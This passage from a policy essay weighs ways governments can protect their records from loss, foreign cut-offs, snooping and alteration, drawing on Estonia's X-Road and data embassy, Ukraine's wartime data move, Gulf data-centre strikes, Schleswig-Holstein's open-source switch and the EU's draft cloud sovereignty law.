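The register checks which agency is making a query but relies on that agency to check the official. An official whose job includes looking up addresses can therefore look up her neighbour, and the log can only be used to detect this afterwards. X-Road also doesn't by itself stop an agency from looking up everyone. At one permitted query a second, an agency could copy the addresses of Estonia's 1.4 million people in about 16 days, and the state would have a pooled database again. In 2025 Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who checks that officials respect the constitution,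 found that agencies had been using an automated system to look up people's bank accounts without a sufficient legal basis.

Dividing data among agencies does little to protect against accidents and can make them worse. Estonian law generally forbids an agency to build a database of facts that another agency already collects, so if the population register fails, no other agency has the official addresses. The agencies also rely on the same identity cards. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 cards, and the government suspended the digital functions of the cards that people had not yet updated.

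The X-Road software is free, so the main expense is connecting old systems to it. Estonia built most of its registers after independence in 1991 and had few old systems to connect. Britain, which was still calculating pensions in 2021 on a system from 1988, would find the work much harder.

### Copies in another country

Estonia protects its most important records from loss with a "data embassy". Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of ten databases, including the population, land and pension registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. As with an embassy, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server room without Estonia's permission. If an army occupied Tallinn and seized the registers there, the copies would still show who owned each house. An Estonian government in exile couldn't collect taxes with them, but it could later use them to prove whose property the occupiers had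 taken.

Luxembourg could still cut the power to the servers that hold Estonia's copies, though this would matter only if Estonia had lost the originals. A copy can also repeat the original's errors. If an intruder changes a land title in Tallinn and the change reaches Luxembourg an hour later, both registers are wrong, so Estonia has to keep older versions too.

Ukraine had to improvise when it moved government data abroad. The law required most of this data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed the rule about a week before Russia invaded in February 2022. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices to carry copies out, and by the end of the year it had moved more than 10 petabytes of data from ministries, universities and companies. Microsoft reported that an early missile strike hit a government data centre. Much of the companies' help was free, and Microsoft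 valued its own at more than $400 million. A country with less foreign support would have had to pay or go without. The move also made Ukraine more dependent on American companies, about three years before the US government suspended Ukraine's access to satellite images.

### Data centres under attack in the Gulf

On 1 March, during the 2026 war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that this knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region and that Iran confirmed it had targeted the sites. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, among other services, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

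A zone is a separate data centre meant to back up the others nearby. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of being down on a given day. If they fail independently, all three will be down on about one day in a million. But an enemy can hit several on the same morning, and Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed for this reason. Further strikes followed until early April. Amazon expected repairs to take several months and told customers to move to other regions and restore what they could from remote backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

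Ukraine's copies of its data were safe because Russia did not want to bomb Poland or Ireland, but the Gulf sites had no such protection from Iran. A copy's safety therefore depends on whether the likely enemy can and will strike the place where it is kept, which may rule out a friendly neighbour. The owner's nationality may also matter, because a government that rents from an American company could lose its data in a war involving the United States.

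### Keys and disconnected systems

A government can also keep the encryption keys to files that a company stores for it. Singal (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* that in October 2026 Microsoft began letting customers keep their root keys in hardware they own, either on their premises or with a trusted third party.

In a typical arrangement, the cloud encrypts each file with its own key and then locks that key with the root key. When an official opens a file, the cloud sends the locked key to the customer's device to be unlocked. If an American court orders Microsoft to hand over the file, Microsoft has only scrambled text unless the device unlocks the key. However, a computer normally has to decrypt a file to search or edit it, and whoever controls the computer might read it then. Some processors now encrypt their working memory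 too, which reduces this risk.

The key doesn't stop Microsoft from switching off the servers. It also adds a new risk, because a fire that destroyed the device and its spares would make the files permanently unreadable.

A government can guard against a supplier switching off its software by running it on the government's own machines with no outside connection. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that customers could run its office software and AI models this way. Microsoft then cannot read the files or shut the system down remotely, but it can still refuse to renew licences or supply security updates. The customer has to install updates, replace broken parts and keep its own backups. A disconnected system suits an intelligence agency better than a benefits office, which exchanges data with banks, employers and other departments all day. Largely for this reason, Zhang would reserve the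 strictest controls for defence, intelligence and classified work.

### Schleswig-Holstein's change of software

Another way to weaken a supplier's hold is to replace its software with open-source programs, which anyone may run, inspect and repair. The International Criminal Court is doing this on a small scale, and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein across its whole administration. In 2024 Schleswig-Holstein decided to move about 30,000 workstations from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free office suite, and later from Windows to Linux.

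By October 2025 the state had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, with over 100 million emails and calendar entries, to open-source programs. By December nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice. The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, compared with one-off spending of €9 million that year.

On those figures the change pays for itself within months, but they exclude staff time. If each of 30,000 employees lost two working days, at €300 a day, the cost would be €18 million, more than a year's savings. The change did disrupt work, with courts and police complaining about delayed emails and the digital minister apologising to staff. An opposition politician said that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new software. Many of the remaining workplaces used specialised programs that work only with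 Microsoft's software.

Schleswig-Holstein can now keep its office programs running whatever Microsoft or the US government decides. It still needs engineers to maintain them and politicians willing to tolerate complaints. Munich moved about 15,000 computers to Linux over a decade, and its council then voted in 2017 to go back to Windows.

### Europe's buying rules

The European Union wants to use public procurement to make such changes easier. In 2025 the Commission drew up criteria for scoring cloud providers on matters such as ownership, exposure to foreign law and supply chains. It used them in April 2026 to award four contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026). That is an average of at most €30 million a year, while the EU as a whole spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American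 IT, according to the EU's own strategy, cited in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law published in June, would go much further. The Commission's reason is that three foreign companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The draft sets four levels of assurance:

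- Level 1 would apply to nearly all cloud services that public bodies buy. The provider must keep its equipment and its customers' data in the EU.
- Level 2 requires the staff who run the service to be in the EU as well. A foreign-controlled provider must also shield its customers from foreign access and foreign sanctions.
- Level 3 requires European ownership and control, with an exception for countries that the Commission has recognised. Such a country must be unable to make cloud companies degrade or disrupt a service.
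- Level 4 allows no exception for foreign owners, and nobody outside the EU may control how the software develops.

The United States would probably fail the test for the exception because it can impose sanctions that stop its companies from serving a customer. Each member state would assess which of its activities need level 2 or above, but police and courts would always need at least level 2.

The draft would also let a public body ignore the levels if no recognised service meets its needs, if a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. Officials could use these exemptions often because there are so few European providers. Officials would also give bidders credit for using European technology, but the draft suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, so a much better foreign bid could still win. EU governments aim to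 adopt the law in late 2027.

The EU's cloud and AI rules might protect governments from foreign orders but slow down work in the meantime. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the rules could push public institutions towards providers with less computing power than the largest companies, when European AI researchers already lack computing power.

### Washington's objections

In a cable on 23 November 2026, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told diplomats to challenge foreign rules that could shut American cloud companies out of government contracts, and to raise the matter by 19 December, according to International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026). The cable named the EU draft, France's certification scheme for secure clouds and debates in Malaysia. Rubio argued that other governments were using worries about the CLOUD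 Act to favour their own companies. He wrote that the act "should not be conflated with China's data access rules", as EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) quotes him. A provider can ask an American court to cancel some orders that conflict with the law of a qualifying country.

American companies' reports give Rubio some support. Zhang points out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have disclosed no case of handing Canadian companies' cloud content to American police, despite tens of thousands of demands from police around the world. But the CLOUD Act covers only the disclosure of data. The American government's power to stop a service comes mostly from sanctions and export controls, so defending the act does not reassure a government that fears a cut-off. American diplomats had already received separate talking points to counter fears of a "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio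 tells US diplomats to push back*.

American companies stand to lose sales under these rules and European ones to gain them, so both sides have a commercial interest in their arguments about security. Business groups from Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain, all allies, also object to the rules. They joined American groups in a letter to EU ministers, CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026).

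Owning data doesn't always keep a foreign government out either. Some American health-aid agreements require the receiving countries to give US officials direct log-ins to sensitive databases those countries own, according to the Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Secretary Rubio on Health Data Sharing Agreements with African Countries* (2026). A health ministry that needs the aid may have little choice but to agree, even if it owns its servers.

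### Separate routes to the facts

These arrangements do little for a parliament that sees only what a minister chooses to send it. To fix that, legislators, judges, auditors and statisticians need their own legal right to inspect the original records, and staff who can understand them.

Greece's public accounts show what can happen without the right to inspect records. In October 2009 a new Greek government said the year's deficit would be about 12.5% of national income, instead of the 3.7% its predecessor had reported. The final figure was above 15%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had largely depended on what Greece sent it, because member states had refused in 2005 to give it auditing powers. They granted those powers in 2010, after the crisis had begun. Greek courts later convicted Andreas Georgiou, the new head of the national statistics office, of sending figures to Eurostat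 without his board's approval, although Eurostat accepted the figures. The right to inspect records is therefore much less useful if a government can punish or dismiss the people who use it, as Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

Auditors can detect widespread falsification with fairly little work. If someone has falsified 1% of a register, an auditor who checks 300 random entries has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. She must be able to check each entry against other evidence, such as a bank statement or a visit to the house. She would almost certainly miss a single changed land title.

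An auditor who uses the ministry's AI system to search its files may miss the same documents as the minister. She needs direct access to the files and, preferably, different software to search them. Each additional person with access could leak or misuse the data, so auditors' searches need to be logged too.

### The case against local ownership

Zhang argues that a government can make its data less safe by insisting on domestic suppliers. The largest cloud companies spend far more on security than a national provider can, and they see attacks all over the world. Intruders mostly get in through stolen passwords and badly configured systems, and changing who owns the systems fixes neither problem. South Korea's government owned the data centre that burned down in Daejeon, and it had no backup of its officials' files elsewhere.

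Cost is a good reason not to duplicate every system, but a weaker reason not to duplicate those a state can't do without. Suppose being cut off from a payment system costs £10 million a day, and a standby copy would reduce the time needed to replace it from 100 days to 10. The copy would prevent £900 million of damage in a cut-off. If the chance of a cut-off is 1% a year, the copy is worth £9 million a year, so a government should buy it for £5 million a year but probably not for £50 million. It may be worth somewhat more, because a supplier or foreign state gains less by threatening a government that can recover in 10 days.

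The most troubling objection is that local control can help a government abuse its own people. According to *US tells diplomats to lobby against foreign data sovereignty laws*, the US government warned in a February 2026 cable that such laws could "undermine civil liberties and enable censorship". Washington has an obvious interest in saying this, but Russia is a real example. Since 2015 Russian law has required companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, where the security services can reach it more easily, and in 2016 Russia blocked LinkedIn for failing to comply. A foreign company can at least refuse a request or make the government go to court.

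This objection applies much more to keeping data under one domestic authority than to dividing it among several. Estonia's arrangements suggest that a state can divide its records and still work well, although Estonia is small and its agencies mostly cooperate. A larger country could use a foreign cloud for daily work while holding its own encryption keys, keeping a tested backup elsewhere and having an independent auditor read the logs. This would cost more and sometimes cause delays, and the country would still have to choose which risks to leave partly unaddressed.

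| Arrangement | Loss by accident | Denial | Observation | Alteration | Gatekeeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated exchange | No help, and each register may be the only one | No central owner can withhold all the data, but each agency can refuse | Logs reveal improper lookups afterwards | Protects data in transit but not the register itself | Helps, because officials can query the source |
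| Copy abroad | Strong, if far enough away | Strong, if the copy can run | Adds a second place to attack | Helps if older versions survive | No help |
| Customer-held keys | Adds the risk of losing the key | No help | Strong for stored data | Provider can delete files but not convincingly forge them | No help |
| Disconnected system | Needs its own backup | Strong until licences or updates run out | Strong against the supplier, weak against insiders | Blocks remote changes but not insiders | No help |
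| Open-source software | No help | Strong against the software's maker, but not the host | Depends on who runs the servers | Outsiders can inspect the code but not the records | No help |
| European ownership rules (levels 3 and 4) | No help | Strong against foreign orders | Strong against foreign orders, weak against the state itself | Little help | No help |
| Independent access for auditors and courts | No help | No help | Adds more people who can read the data | Good at finding widespread changes | Strong, if officials can't dismiss the checkers |
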